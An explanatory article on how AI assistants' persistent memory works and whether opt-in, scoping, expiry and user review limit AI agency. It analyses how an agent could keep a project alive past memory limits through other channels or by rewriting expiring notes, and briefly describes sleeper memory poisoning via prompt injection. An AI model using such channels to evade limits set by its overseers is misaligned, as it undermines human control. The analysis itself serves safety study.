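# Memory scoping, expiry and user-inspectable memory as limits on AI agency

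## How assistants remember, and what a limit on agency would be

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot are programs that pass a user's words to a large language model and return the text it produces. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop and lets it take actions such as searching files, sending email or changing code. At first, these products carried no information from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT gained a memory feature that does this in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the feature. Anthropic, GitHub and other companies now offer similar features.

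The makers attached controls to these features. Some products store nothing until the user agrees. Some keep a separate memory for each project or delete entries after a set number of days, and several let users read and delete what the system has stored. Companies mostly present the controls as a way to protect privacy or keep information up to date. Some AI safety researchers are interested in them because a system that keeps nothing from one day to the next will have difficulty working towards a goal for a year. A limit on memory might therefore also limit agency, the capacity to pursue goals through one's own choices of action. Whether the controls on the market limit agency, or protect privacy without much effect on agency, depends on how memory works.

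### What a memory feature adds to a language model

A language model by itself remembers nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and after that it takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes every call to the model as beginning from scratch. Beyond its training, the model has only the text it is given. The context window is the most text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are chunks of about four characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a window of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

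Even within one conversation, a model appears to remember only because the software around it includes the earlier messages in each new prompt. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper on whether language-model agents should be called agents, observe that these prompts "merely carry forward relevant text from earlier exchanges". Each new session, meaning one conversation or one run of an agent, starts with an empty context, apart from anything the software loads into it. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic's engineers named this as the core difficulty with long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

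*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes long context, which is how much text a model can attend to at once, from long-term memory, which is whether information from one session is still available in a later one. A system with an enormous context window has no long-term memory if it starts each session blank. A system can also store a user's preferences between unrelated short chats without ever taking on a long task. Such a store may raise serious privacy concerns while doing very little to help the system pursue goals.

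Persistent memory is information that a system stores outside the model's weights in one session and can use in later ones. Suppose a bakery owner tells an assistant on 2 January that she wants to change flour suppliers before April and has ruled out one firm because it delivers late.

First, someone or something has to choose what to keep. The owner may say "remember this", the model may decide for itself, or a separate process may review the conversation afterwards. Mistakes can start at this step. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry group, gives the example of a user who picks the programming language Python for one prototype, which is not evidence of a lasting preference. Second, the system writes this information to a store, perhaps as a row in a database or a line in a text file. The wording matters because later sessions may see only the entry,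 and "dislikes late deliveries" would lead to different advice than "has rejected this firm".

Third, the store keeps the entry until someone deletes it, a timer runs out or a newer entry replaces it. Fourth, in a later session, the software retrieves the entry, either by loading the whole store or by searching for entries relevant to the new question. Fifth, it adds the retrieved entries to the context alongside the user's new message. The stored information affects the model only at this last step, when it can influence the model much as if the owner had just typed it.

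That is convenient but somewhat dangerous. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", because a passing remark can later be retrieved as if it were established knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish permission to store something from the authority of the stored thing to influence an action. For example, a system may be allowed to keep a supplier's brochure but not to follow an instruction in it.

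Researchers have put more work into storing and retrieving information than into deleting it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state. The share of each year's papers that dealt with forgetting, auditing or undoing rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026, but the share that dealt with undoing stayed under 10%.

### Forms of memory

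Current products use four main forms of memory, often several at once. Explicit saved items are separate facts that the user dictates or the model adds. A summary built from past chats is a profile of the user that a background process keeps updating; OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". Search over past chats needs no profile, because the model queries the old conversations when needed. Claude's memory once worked entirely this way. The developer Simon Willison found that it consisted of two search tools, whose use was visible in the chat. The fourth form is plain files, common among coding agents, in which an agent writes notes to a folder and reads them in later sessions.

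Assistants mix several forms of memory, and the mixing matters more than any one form. Claude can now search old chats and carry remembered context into new conversations and tasks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for a single reply. Anything that lets one session leave information for a later one is a channel. A memory store is one channel, and the setting labelled "memory" may control only that one.

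### Four measures and four purposes

The controls fall into four kinds, which act at different steps. Opt-in storage acts on writing, because the system stores nothing until the user switches the feature on. Under default-on storage, the feature runs until the user switches it off. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced a change from opt-in to default-on. Scoping acts on both writing and retrieval, because it restricts which sessions can read or write a given memory, for example only those in one project.

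Expiry limits how long a system keeps an entry. Under renewable expiry, the system deletes an entry after a set time without use, and each use restarts the clock. Under hard expiry, it deletes the entry and its copies on a fixed date, even if the entry is still in use. The last measure is user review and deletion, in which a person reads the entries and removes some. This covers only visible memory, the part the product shows. For example, ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable for it.

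People want these measures for at least four reasons. One is privacy, which here means keeping information from people and settings its owner does not want it to reach. Kasneci and Kasneci cite work in which attackers extracted private content from an agent's memory without access to its inner workings.

Memories can also become inaccurate as stored information goes out of date, often without anyone telling the assistant. In an example from OpenAI, a user back home in California asks for late takeaway and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore, because the assistant's memory still lists her as travelling there. According to AAIF, a test called STALE measured this problem with 400 scenarios in which later evidence made an old memory invalid without directly contradicting it, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

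Memory creates a security risk because it can prolong the effects of a prompt injection, which would otherwise end with the session. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. AAIF describes an attack called sleeper memory poisoning, in which a web page or document leads an assistant to save a false memory that lies dormant and then influences later conversations. In other experiments it covers, the agents that wrote and retrieved memories most readily were also the easiest to exploit.

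The fourth purpose is limiting agency: keeping a system from carrying a project further, or for longer, than people have decided it should.

GitHub deletes Copilot's stored facts and preferences after 28 days without use, and its documentation says this is to prevent stale information. The timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks an entry and uses it. This is sensible for accuracy, since an entry that has just passed a check against the code is probably still true. It is counterproductive as a limit on agency, because the entries that belong to a live project are in regular use and therefore survive.

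Deletion has a similar problem. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent with lasting state should be able to show what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, so that people can trace and repair the damage if the state turns out to be wrong. A privacy rule that erases everything after a month may erase that evidence.

### Why persistence counts as a mark of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the safety argument. It describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is its ability to gain and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer one outcome to another, other things being equal. Such a preference is in a sense arbitrary, since the system could have had the opposite one, so a system that acts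 on it over time needs some lasting state that records which one it has. Without that state, goal-directedness weakens. The paper argues that the dangers it warns of, above all an irreversible loss of human control, require all three pillars, so removing one would deal with most of the risk.

Following this reasoning, they propose a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how probable an answer is and has no goals in the world. Each question goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier questions, and the same question always gets the same result. They explain that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent. An agent with a memory feature routinely does something close to this.

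Others agree that memory and agency are connected but disagree about whether the connection is desirable. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes the state that any running program has from an agent's memory, which holds its beliefs, commitments and goals and so affects what it decides next. Perrier and Bennett count persistence, by which they mean keeping an identity across separate runs, among the preconditions of agency, and conclude that language-model agents meet it poorly. They see the missing state as a defect that makes such agents unreliable, whereas Bengio and colleagues consider a system without it safer. Both papers link persistence to agency, so if persistence comes from the store and the software around the model, whoever controls the store also has some control over the agency.

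It is unclear how much control memory limits give, because some of what makes a system pursue goals is not in any memory store. Bengio and colleagues say that the training after a model's first pass over human text, such as reinforcement learning from people's ratings, typically makes it goal-directed. That tendency is in the weights, so it is present at the start of every session and memory limits cannot remove it. They can remove the record of how far a particular plan has progressed. A system that has the same goal in every session but no record of what it did before is a much weaker planner, though perhaps still a troublesome one. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of the question it receives, and they propose leaving any mention of the AI out of the question.

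### What a project across sessions needs

Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent to find a new supplier by April and move the account. Suppliers take days to reply, so the agent will need more than one session. A cross-session project is work towards one goal over several sessions, each building on the last. It has four requirements.

To carry a project across sessions, an agent needs a record of the goal, which may be a single line, because a new session otherwise starts with no information about the project. It also needs a record of progress, such as which firms it has written to, what they quoted and which have yet to answer. Without this, it starts over each time and may write to the same firm twice. Something must also start the next session, such as a message from the owner, a daily timer or an incoming reply. The agent also needs permission to act, such as access to the mailbox, a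 login for the ordering system and authority to spend money.

Memory settings affect the first two of these, but often only one of them. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, tells developers to use persistent memory for durable information, "not temporary task status". Progress therefore tends to be recorded in files and task lists instead. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes a framework in which the agent keeps its plans, results and notes in a folder, which serves as the authoritative record of the task. At each step the software rebuilds the model's context from those files and a small fixed number of recent actions, such as ten. The context stays about the same size however long the task runs, while the folder can grow as needed. A limited context window therefore does not limit the length of a project.

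Records of the agent's work can also exist outside its memory. Its messages to suppliers stay in the owner's sent mail, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read them in a later session to see how far the work has got, even if someone has emptied every memory store in between.

The other two requirements do not concern memory. An agent can keep a project going without running continuously. Ding and colleagues count a system that wakes once a day as "always-on" if it acts on what it has retained, but not one that runs continuously and wipes its state between requests. Permission deserves separate treatment because Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that lasting permission is a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent with a standing right to change live systems may keep using it after the rules have changed or the assumptions behind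 it no longer hold. They want such rights to come with conditions for renewal, a budget and a way to revoke them.

If one of the four is missing, a person can supply it. The owner can paste yesterday's notes into the chat each morning, and the search for flour continues. But the project then depends on her, and it stops on the day she does not bother. The safety arguments concern the agency of systems that need no such help.

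### The horizon test

How long could a system keep a project going on its own records? The test for this is the reference's own and comes from none of the works cited. Call the horizon the longest time over which information from one session can still shape a later one, through any channel. The horizon equals the longest lifetime among all the channels that the system can read and write. With channels whose lifetimes are L₁ to Lₙ:

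H = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

It is the maximum rather than the minimum because the channels operate in parallel, and a project needs only one of them to still be open.

Suppose the bakery's agent has three channels. Its memory deletes each entry after 28 days, but the agent can also search a chat history that the provider keeps indefinitely, and read and write a shared folder with no time limit. On 2 January the agent records the goal and the first two quotes in all three. The memory entry expires on 30 January. On 1 March a new session finds nothing in memory, reads the notes in the folder and writes to the next firm. The horizon is the longest of the three limits, so it is unlimited, not the 28 days someone would infer from the memory settings alone.

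Cutting the memory to seven days would not change the horizon, and neither would limiting the chat history to 90 days while the folder stayed as it was. The horizon becomes finite only when every channel has a limit. With limits of 28 days for memory, 90 for chats and 60 for the folder, it would be 90 days.

The test gives the wrong answer unless lifetimes include renewal and copying. If a single channel has a 28-day expiry and a session runs every 20 days, the second session can read a note on day 20 and write it out again, the third can do the same on day 40, and the note lasts indefinitely. Renewable expiry extends the lifetime automatically with each use, so an entry used once in each period has no finite lifetime. Only hard expiry sets one, but it is difficult to carry out because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a deletion often changes the main store while summaries and search indexes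 retain the content.

It also matters whether the agent can both read and write the memory. If a manager writes a file of instructions that the agent can read but not alter, the file passes on the manager's wishes, but no session can use it to pass information to the next. Nor can a session pass information through a log that the agent writes but later sessions cannot open. People can still read such a log, which offers a way around the conflict between deletion and audit, since staff keep the evidence of what the agent did without leaving the agent a channel. Turning off ChatGPT's memory closes the channel only while the setting stays off, because the old chats remain and OpenAI notes that turning memory on again may produce new memories from them.

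The horizon is an upper limit on how long a system can keep a project going. A channel that holds one short line for ever will not support a complicated plan, and searches miss things. In a review of evidence up to the end of August 2026, Zhu and Cai found much stronger public evidence that agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. An unlimited horizon therefore means that memory limits do not stop a system from keeping a project going, though something else may.

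Projects vary in length, meaning how long they run, and in breadth, meaning how many areas of a person's or firm's affairs they draw on. The search for flour might last three months and need only the correspondence with suppliers, which makes it long and narrow. Planning a staff party takes an afternoon, but an agent might consult the calendar, the payroll, the bank balance and private messages about allergies. Expiry limits only length and scoping only breadth, so an agent that can see just one code repository may still look after it for ten years.

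Many privacy complaints are about the breadth of an assistant's memory, as when something a person said about her health turns up in a document for work. The safety argument depends on limiting both duration and breadth, because longer memory lets an agent carry out a plan over time and broader memory gives it more information to use. Bengio and colleagues therefore list a short planning horizon as one precaution, and narrower knowledge and a smaller range of actions as another.

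## ChatGPT's move from remembering on request to remembering by default

OpenAI has widened what ChatGPT remembers several times since 2024, and each time most users got the wider version without asking for it. Quartz reported that memory was on by default when OpenAI began testing it in February 2024, so people who did not want it had to turn it off in settings. The setting then controlled a list of short notes, but by late 2026 it controlled a profile that software keeps rewriting in the background, using past chats and, on some plans, files and email.

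### From a list of notes to a profile

The first version of ChatGPT's memory stored separate facts. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the test, gives as examples a user who wants action items at the bottom of meeting notes and another whose toddler loves jellyfish. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI said it was steering the model away from saving sensitive facts, such as health details, unless the user asked.

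OpenAI later said that the model saved things only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. "On request" therefore fairly describes how the 2024 feature mostly worked, though not its default. After the test, OpenAI added a notice that appeared whenever the model saved something, with a link to the full list. By September 2024, free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts all had the memory feature.

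On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list of saved memories. This was the first version of dreaming, the background process that reads the chat history and works out what to carry forward. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something, and the software now chose most of what it kept. Memory now covered far more for people who had left it on, while those who had already opted out stayed out. OpenAI offered this to paying users first. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, which the company described as giving short-term continuity, while subscribers got a longer-term understanding of the user.

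Simon Willison disliked the change, as he explains in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). He describes asking ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume and getting a picture with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a town he had mentioned in other chats. He also had to restart a test of whether a model could guess where a photograph was taken, because he realised it could have got the answer from his earlier conversations.

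Willison used a prompt that someone else had shared to get ChatGPT to print out what it held on him. The summary covered the programming languages he used, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans. It also included statistics, such as the shares of his recent messages rated as good interactions (25%) and bad ones (7%). Willison had first assumed that ChatGPT searched his old chats when it needed them, but an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger persuaded him that it loaded this summary into the context at the start of every new chat.

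His objection was mainly about controlling what went into the model's context, because that determines the answer, and had little to do with who else might see the summary. The 2024 list let him read each note and delete the unhelpful ones, but the new feature did not. He conceded that the model's choices of what to keep were fairly good.

Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) paired his complaint with a reply from Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team. Ahmed said that only the user can see their memories, and that users can delete a memory, delete the chat it came from or tell ChatGPT what to forget. That is a reasonable answer to a privacy worry, but it does not help a user who cannot tell which parts of their past are shaping a particular reply.

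Willison wanted memory within projects, the folders in which ChatGPT users group chats, files and instructions on one subject. OpenAI released this in August 2025 as project-only memory. Chats in such a project can use one another, but nothing passes between them and the rest of the account. In *ChatGPT release notes*, a post about the launch, Willison wrote that it "looks like exactly what I described back in May".

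Project-only memory answered his objection well, but only for users who went looking for it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explains that a user had to open "More options" while creating a project and change the memory setting. Otherwise the project shared its memory with everything else. A year later OpenAI let users change the setting on existing projects, and it keeps shared projects on project-only memory permanently. Like other forms of scoping, the setting limits where memories can be used but not how long they are kept.

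According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from May 2026 Plus and Pro users could get answers that drew on their saved files and a connected Gmail account. On 4 June the company began to roll out what it calls improved memory. Dreaming, which had supplemented the saved list, became the main system, updating the whole memory without being prompted.

OpenAI said it made the change to improve accuracy. Saved notes went stale and contradicted one another, and the company had hundreds of millions of users whose memories might have to last for years. Plus and Pro users got twice the previous capacity. Free users had to wait until OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth, so cost was at least part of the reason they didn't get the full version sooner. Users who prefer the old list can go back to it where that option exists.

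### What the user can see and change

Users also gained more controls. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page starts with the memory summary, a written overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers. When the summary launched, the technology news site The Decoder reported that it sorts the information under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. A user can type in a correction, highlight a passage and amend it, or choose "Don't mention this again". Another option deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off.

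The second control appears under individual answers. When ChatGPT has used personal context, a "Sources" button may list the past chats, saved memories, instructions, files or emails that contributed. The user can open a source, mark it as irrelevant or, in some cases, delete it. This control comes closest to meeting Willison's complaint because it links a particular answer to the sources behind it. He would have seen where the Half Moon Bay sign came from without having to ask.

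OpenAI acknowledges that sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, and that the summary may omit details, including those from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Much the same software selects what to remember and what to show, so a user who checks the summary is relying on the system she is trying to check. Independent auditors have measured the gap between visible and stored memory in several assistants. ChatGPT also has no separate storage limit on what it can draw from chat history, so the record can keep growing as long as the user keeps chatting and does not delete the chats.

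Users who want a conversation without memory can use a temporary chat, which stays out of their history and creates no memories. Until August 2026, temporary chats could not use existing memories either. OpenAI then let users choose, at the start of each temporary chat, whether to personalise it. Personalised chats can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, which are ChatGPT's connections to other apps. Unpersonalised chats, the default, use none of these. Users cannot change their choice once the conversation has begun.

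An unpersonalised temporary chat neither reads from ChatGPT's memory nor writes to it. A personalised one can read from memory but not write to it, although a plugin that edits a calendar could presumably still make a lasting change outside ChatGPT. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat that memory can draw on.

Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 to hide selected conversations behind a PIN, are similarly one-way. They can read regular memory, but new messages in them do not personalise other chats. If the user permanently unlocks a chat, memory may use all of it. Whatever the settings, OpenAI reserves the right to use context in some ways for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

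Most of the other controls remove one copy of a piece of information and leave the rest alone:

| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| Deletes a chat | Any separate saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions of the fact in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
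| Turns off "Reference chat history" | The chats and the saved memories; OpenAI schedules what it derived from the chats for deletion within 30 days |
| Turns off Memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns it back on |
| Disconnects an app | Past conversations that already used the app's content |

### Removing one fact

Suppose the bakery owner from the earlier examples mentions in a chat in March that she may sell the business, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. The idea also appears in an email to her accountant in her connected Gmail account, and in a valuation she uploaded, which ChatGPT keeps in her Library, its file store. In June she decides not to sell and wants ChatGPT to have no record of the idea.

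A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a sale may have to remove it from five places. Deleting the saved memory leaves the chat, so she deletes that too. The valuation file stays in the Library until she removes it. She can delete the email in Gmail, or disconnect the account and lose the use of it for everything else. The background process has probably also added the sale to the memory summary, which she would have to correct as well.

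A user has at least five places to clear. Any other chat in which the subject came up counts separately, and disconnecting Gmail doesn't affect chats that have already used the accountant's email. In 2025 Willison found that the way to stop a silly conversation from influencing later ones was to archive it, but OpenAI's list of places to clear includes archived chats, so archiving is not a reliable way to remove information now. The search tool that OpenAI added in July 2026 helps with two of the five places, chats and files.

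Even then the removal takes time to spread through the system, and legal orders can interfere with it, as when a US court in 2025 ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. In 2024, users had to delete both the memory and the chat to remove something fully. OpenAI's shorter help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, still lists only those two steps. Each source that OpenAI has since connected to memory is another place users have to check.

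This is mainly a privacy problem, but the spare copies also matter for agency. If the owner wanted ChatGPT to drop a project but missed one of the five places, ChatGPT could resume it from that copy in a later session.

### Work that starts without a message

A project that runs across sessions also needs something to start each session. At first, the user did this by typing. OpenAI later added scheduled tasks, which run at a set time or on a repeating schedule, and Pulse, which prepared daily updates for Pro subscribers. In June 2026 it announced that it was replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks. It told Pulse users that they could ask for a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats, so memory can supply the topics for a scheduled task.

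Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer jobs, have also been able to set a task to run when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a pull request changes on GitHub. A reply from a flour supplier could therefore start the next step in the bakery's search without anyone prompting the agent.

OpenAI went further with dots, which its launch post of 29 September 2026, *Introducing dots*, presents as always-on agents that can work on their own. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carries context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. In October OpenAI began letting some users text their dots. A dot uses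 the same memory on the phone and in the ChatGPT app, and it can send the first message.

OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that Plus subscribers worldwide would get dots. In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, a dot keeps looking for customers as the user's business grows. OpenAI promises that dots "find ways to help before you ask".

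That last promise changes the role of memory. In a scheduled task, the user states the goal and the timer determines when the task runs. A dot that spots the cheaper television has found a small goal of its own by combining what it knows about the user with something it saw. The user still decides whether the refund goes ahead, but she did not ask the dot to look for one. By the definition in the previous section, a system that selects its own tasks has more agency than one that waits for instructions, even if most of the tasks are harmless and welcome.

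The controls on this work concern permission far more than memory. According to Keverenge, dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that the user writes and a separate check before a dot acts. By default, plugins in general can take low-risk actions without asking. In September 2026 OpenAI extended this default to new health data connections, explaining that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen not to be asked each time. Permission can also carry over between tasks, since a website login in ChatGPT Work's browser may remain active after the user signs in.

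A few limits affect whether a project keeps going. Scheduled tasks cannot run more than once an hour, and free users can have three active at a time, each running at most once a day. Unattended tasks may also pause automatically after a period of inactivity. Renewable expiry, described in the previous section, keeps a memory alive for as long as the system uses it, but this rule seems to depend on the person's attention, so a project its owner has forgotten would eventually stop. The rule stops the task from running but does not affect the agent's records. OpenAI announced it for scheduled tasks, and it would matter as much for dots, which OpenAI markets for ongoing responsibilities, only if they had a similar rule.

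One memory setting does remove an agent, because ChatGPT Work is unavailable in projects that use project-only memory. A user who isolates a project's memory therefore loses the tool best suited to pursuing the project over a long period. OpenAI does not give a reason in its release note. The owner of an unshared project can get the agent back by switching to default memory. Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting that OpenAI opened to all signed-in users in June 2026, limits agency more than any of the memory controls do. It restricts live browsing, file downloads and agent mode to make it harder for a prompt injection to steal data.

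### What opting in would limit

Companies have not settled on one default. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity. It planned to have Recall on by default on new Copilot+ PCs, but made it opt-in that June after security researchers objected. In August 2025, Google began personalising Gemini's answers from past chats by default. GitHub started Copilot's memory as opt-in and later switched it on for individual subscribers.

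OpenAI uses both approaches. Its Computer History feature, released on the Mac in August 2026, serves a similar purpose to Recall. It records interactions with apps and websites, without screenshots, and is off until the user turns it on. Improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work. OpenAI seems to ask first where the data is most sensitive or the customer is most likely to object. These defaults can change, though. OpenAI left dots off for Enterprise customers at launch, then turned them on about nine weeks later.

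An opt-in rule would protect privacy considerably if it held, because the many people who never open the settings page would have no profile. Willison disliked the dossier feature but kept it on because he wanted to see what ordinary users see, which is whatever the default gives them.

An opt-in rule would do much less to limit agency. Consent determines whether a memory exists, but not how long it lasts, what the system does with it or what can trigger its use. The people most likely to opt in are also the ones who want an assistant to run their projects for months, so the rule would have the least effect on the systems that work over the longest periods.

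Consent can also become out of date. Someone who agreed in 2024 to a list of notes would not thereby have agreed to a summary of every past chat, or to one that draws on email. For an opt-in to remain meaningful, OpenAI would have had to ask users again in April 2025 and in 2026.

Refusing memory doesn't close the other channels either. Suppose the bakery owner had declined it from the beginning. She could still give ChatGPT Work the task of finding a new flour supplier by April, set it to run whenever a message arrives in Gmail, and let it read the correspondence to see which firms have replied. The goal would be in the task's instructions and the progress in her mailbox. Her refusal would keep what she had said about her health or family out of the work, but it wouldn't stop the search.

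## Claude's separate memory for each project

When Claude began writing memories for itself in September 2025, Anthropic gave each project its own memory, which could not be read from other projects. This separation was on by default, whereas ChatGPT users have to choose it in a setting. Anthropic has since loosened the separation, but it remains the main example of scoping in a widely used assistant.

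A project is a workspace for one subject. Anthropic's *What are projects?* explains that each project has its own chats, instructions and knowledge base of files that the user uploads. Free users can create up to five projects. On the Team and Enterprise plans, which are for organisations, colleagues can work together in shared projects.

### What a session inside a project can reach

Suppose the bakery owner keeps a project called Flour for her supplier search and opens a new chat in it. Claude starts with the project's instructions and files. It also has the project's memory, which holds what it saved from earlier work there, and her account memory, which comes from chats outside any project. If she has a paid plan and asks about an old conversation, Claude can search only the earlier chats in Flour. It saves anything new it chooses to remember in Flour's memory.

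A chat outside any project can search other chats outside projects, but not those inside them. If the user has memory turned on, the chat can still draw on what Claude has saved in the memories of their projects. Information therefore passes in both directions between each project and the rest of the account, but not directly from one project to another.

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic still described a project's context as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By late November, according to Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?*, users who wanted that separation had to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Claude, like ChatGPT, now fully isolates a project only if the user changes a default.

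The new default may also let information pass indirectly between projects. Suppose the owner has a second project, Staff, and asks in an ordinary chat what she should deal with this week. Claude can use Staff's memory to answer, and might save something from the answer to her account memory, which Flour can read. Anthropic's description doesn't rule this out. Users can also connect projects on purpose. Anthropic's *Organize your tasks with projects in Claude Cowork* lists a linked chat project among the context a project can include.

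Anthropic separated project memories to keep work information confidential. Its launch post, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, said that planning for a product launch would stay apart from client work, and confidential discussions apart from general operations. It called the boundaries "a safety guardrail that keeps sensitive conversations contained". Safety here means keeping information from turning up in the wrong place, which is the privacy purpose. The post also advertised memory as a way to keep complex work moving, with sales teams keeping client context from one deal to the next.

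### From memory on request to memory by default

Claude's first memory feature, in August 2025, searched past chats only when the user asked. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* described this as more privacy-minded than ChatGPT's memory.

Willison (2025) had just praised the visible search tools in *Claude Memory* when he learned that Anthropic had announced a second feature the day before. It generated a memory from the chat history, and he thought it looked much more like OpenAI's, but he was glad that users could read and edit it.

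According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Team plans got generated memory on 11 September 2025, Enterprise plans a week later and Max, the most expensive individual plan at the time, on 23 October, with the cheaper Pro plan to follow within two weeks. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reported that memory was off for Max and Pro subscribers until they switched it on. Anthropic had tested whether memory made Claude more sycophantic or led to more harmful conversations, and adjusted the feature after finding problems.

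Free users got memory on 2 March 2026. *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, a Syracuse University guide by Glennon, says that both the search and the generated memory were on by default. In under five months, memory had gone from opt-in to opt-out for individual users. Competition was probably part of the reason. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026), Anthropic was trying to hold on to a surge of new consumers, and ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan.

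Anthropic was slower to change the default for organisations. An organisation's owners, who administer its account, decide whether its members can use memory, and for most of 2026 each member then had to turn it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* suggested that this put the decision on compliance staff instead of the employee. In most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member. The exceptions include government customers and those that handle health records under US law. Older organisations keep the opt-in rule, so the default will shift gradually as new customers join.

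### Saving during the conversation

Until July 2026, Claude rewrote a summary of the user's chats about once a day. Anthropic then replaced the summary with separate entries, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. OpenAI had made the opposite change, replacing separate notes with a profile.

Claude's memory entries are short files on individual topics, and the user can open, correct or delete each one. Anthropic's 25 August announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September, which Claude takes into account in the next conversation. If a user corrects a company's old name in one file, the correction applies to every later chat.

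Saving immediately also has a drawback because, as The Next Web pointed out, it removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided the exchange was not worth keeping.

By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive subjects such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in, for example, so that recipes account for a gluten allergy. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves sensitive information, and removes those entries if the user later turns the setting off. David Gewirtz of ZDNET objected that someone who wants help with a problem may not find repeated warnings reassuring. Claude never saves government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

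These rules apply only to memory. If the owner mentions a baker's back injury in the Staff project, Claude should leave it out of memory, but on a paid plan it can still find the remark by searching that project's chats. The rule is stricter for chats that use bank accounts linked through Anthropic's Personal Finance feature. Anthropic says Claude should neither save these chats to memory nor search them later.

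The exclusions have little bearing on agency, because Anthropic's list of things that Claude does remember includes "Project details and ongoing work". A memory limit meant to restrict agency would cover those first, and would not need to cover a gluten allergy.

The August update also gave the same memory to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks such as preparing reports and budgets. Cowork can use what Claude learns in chat, and chat can use what comes up in Cowork tasks. Cowork uses account memory only when it runs on Anthropic's servers, not when it runs on the user's own computer. The Next Web considered the combination of memory and the ability to act more significant than either alone, because a system that can act now also has months of information about its user.

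According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users could not keep memory on in chat while turning it off in Cowork. Anthropic now lets them turn memory off for a single chat or task before it starts. In September it also began merging chat and Cowork so that users can hand over a long job in any conversation, though some users wanted to keep the two separate.

### When the chat goes and the memory stays

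Under the old daily summary, deleting a chat also removed what Claude had derived from it, normally within 24 hours. Glennon relied on this rule in her guide. Someone who had spent an hour arranging catering for a meeting, and didn't want Claude to suggest catering in later chats, could delete the conversation.

That advice no longer works for most users. Under the new system, entries stay when the user deletes the chat they came from, and the user has to find and delete each one separately. This suits people who want to tidy their chat list without making Claude forget what they told it. But deleting the chat also removes the record of where an entry came from, which makes a mistaken entry harder to check.

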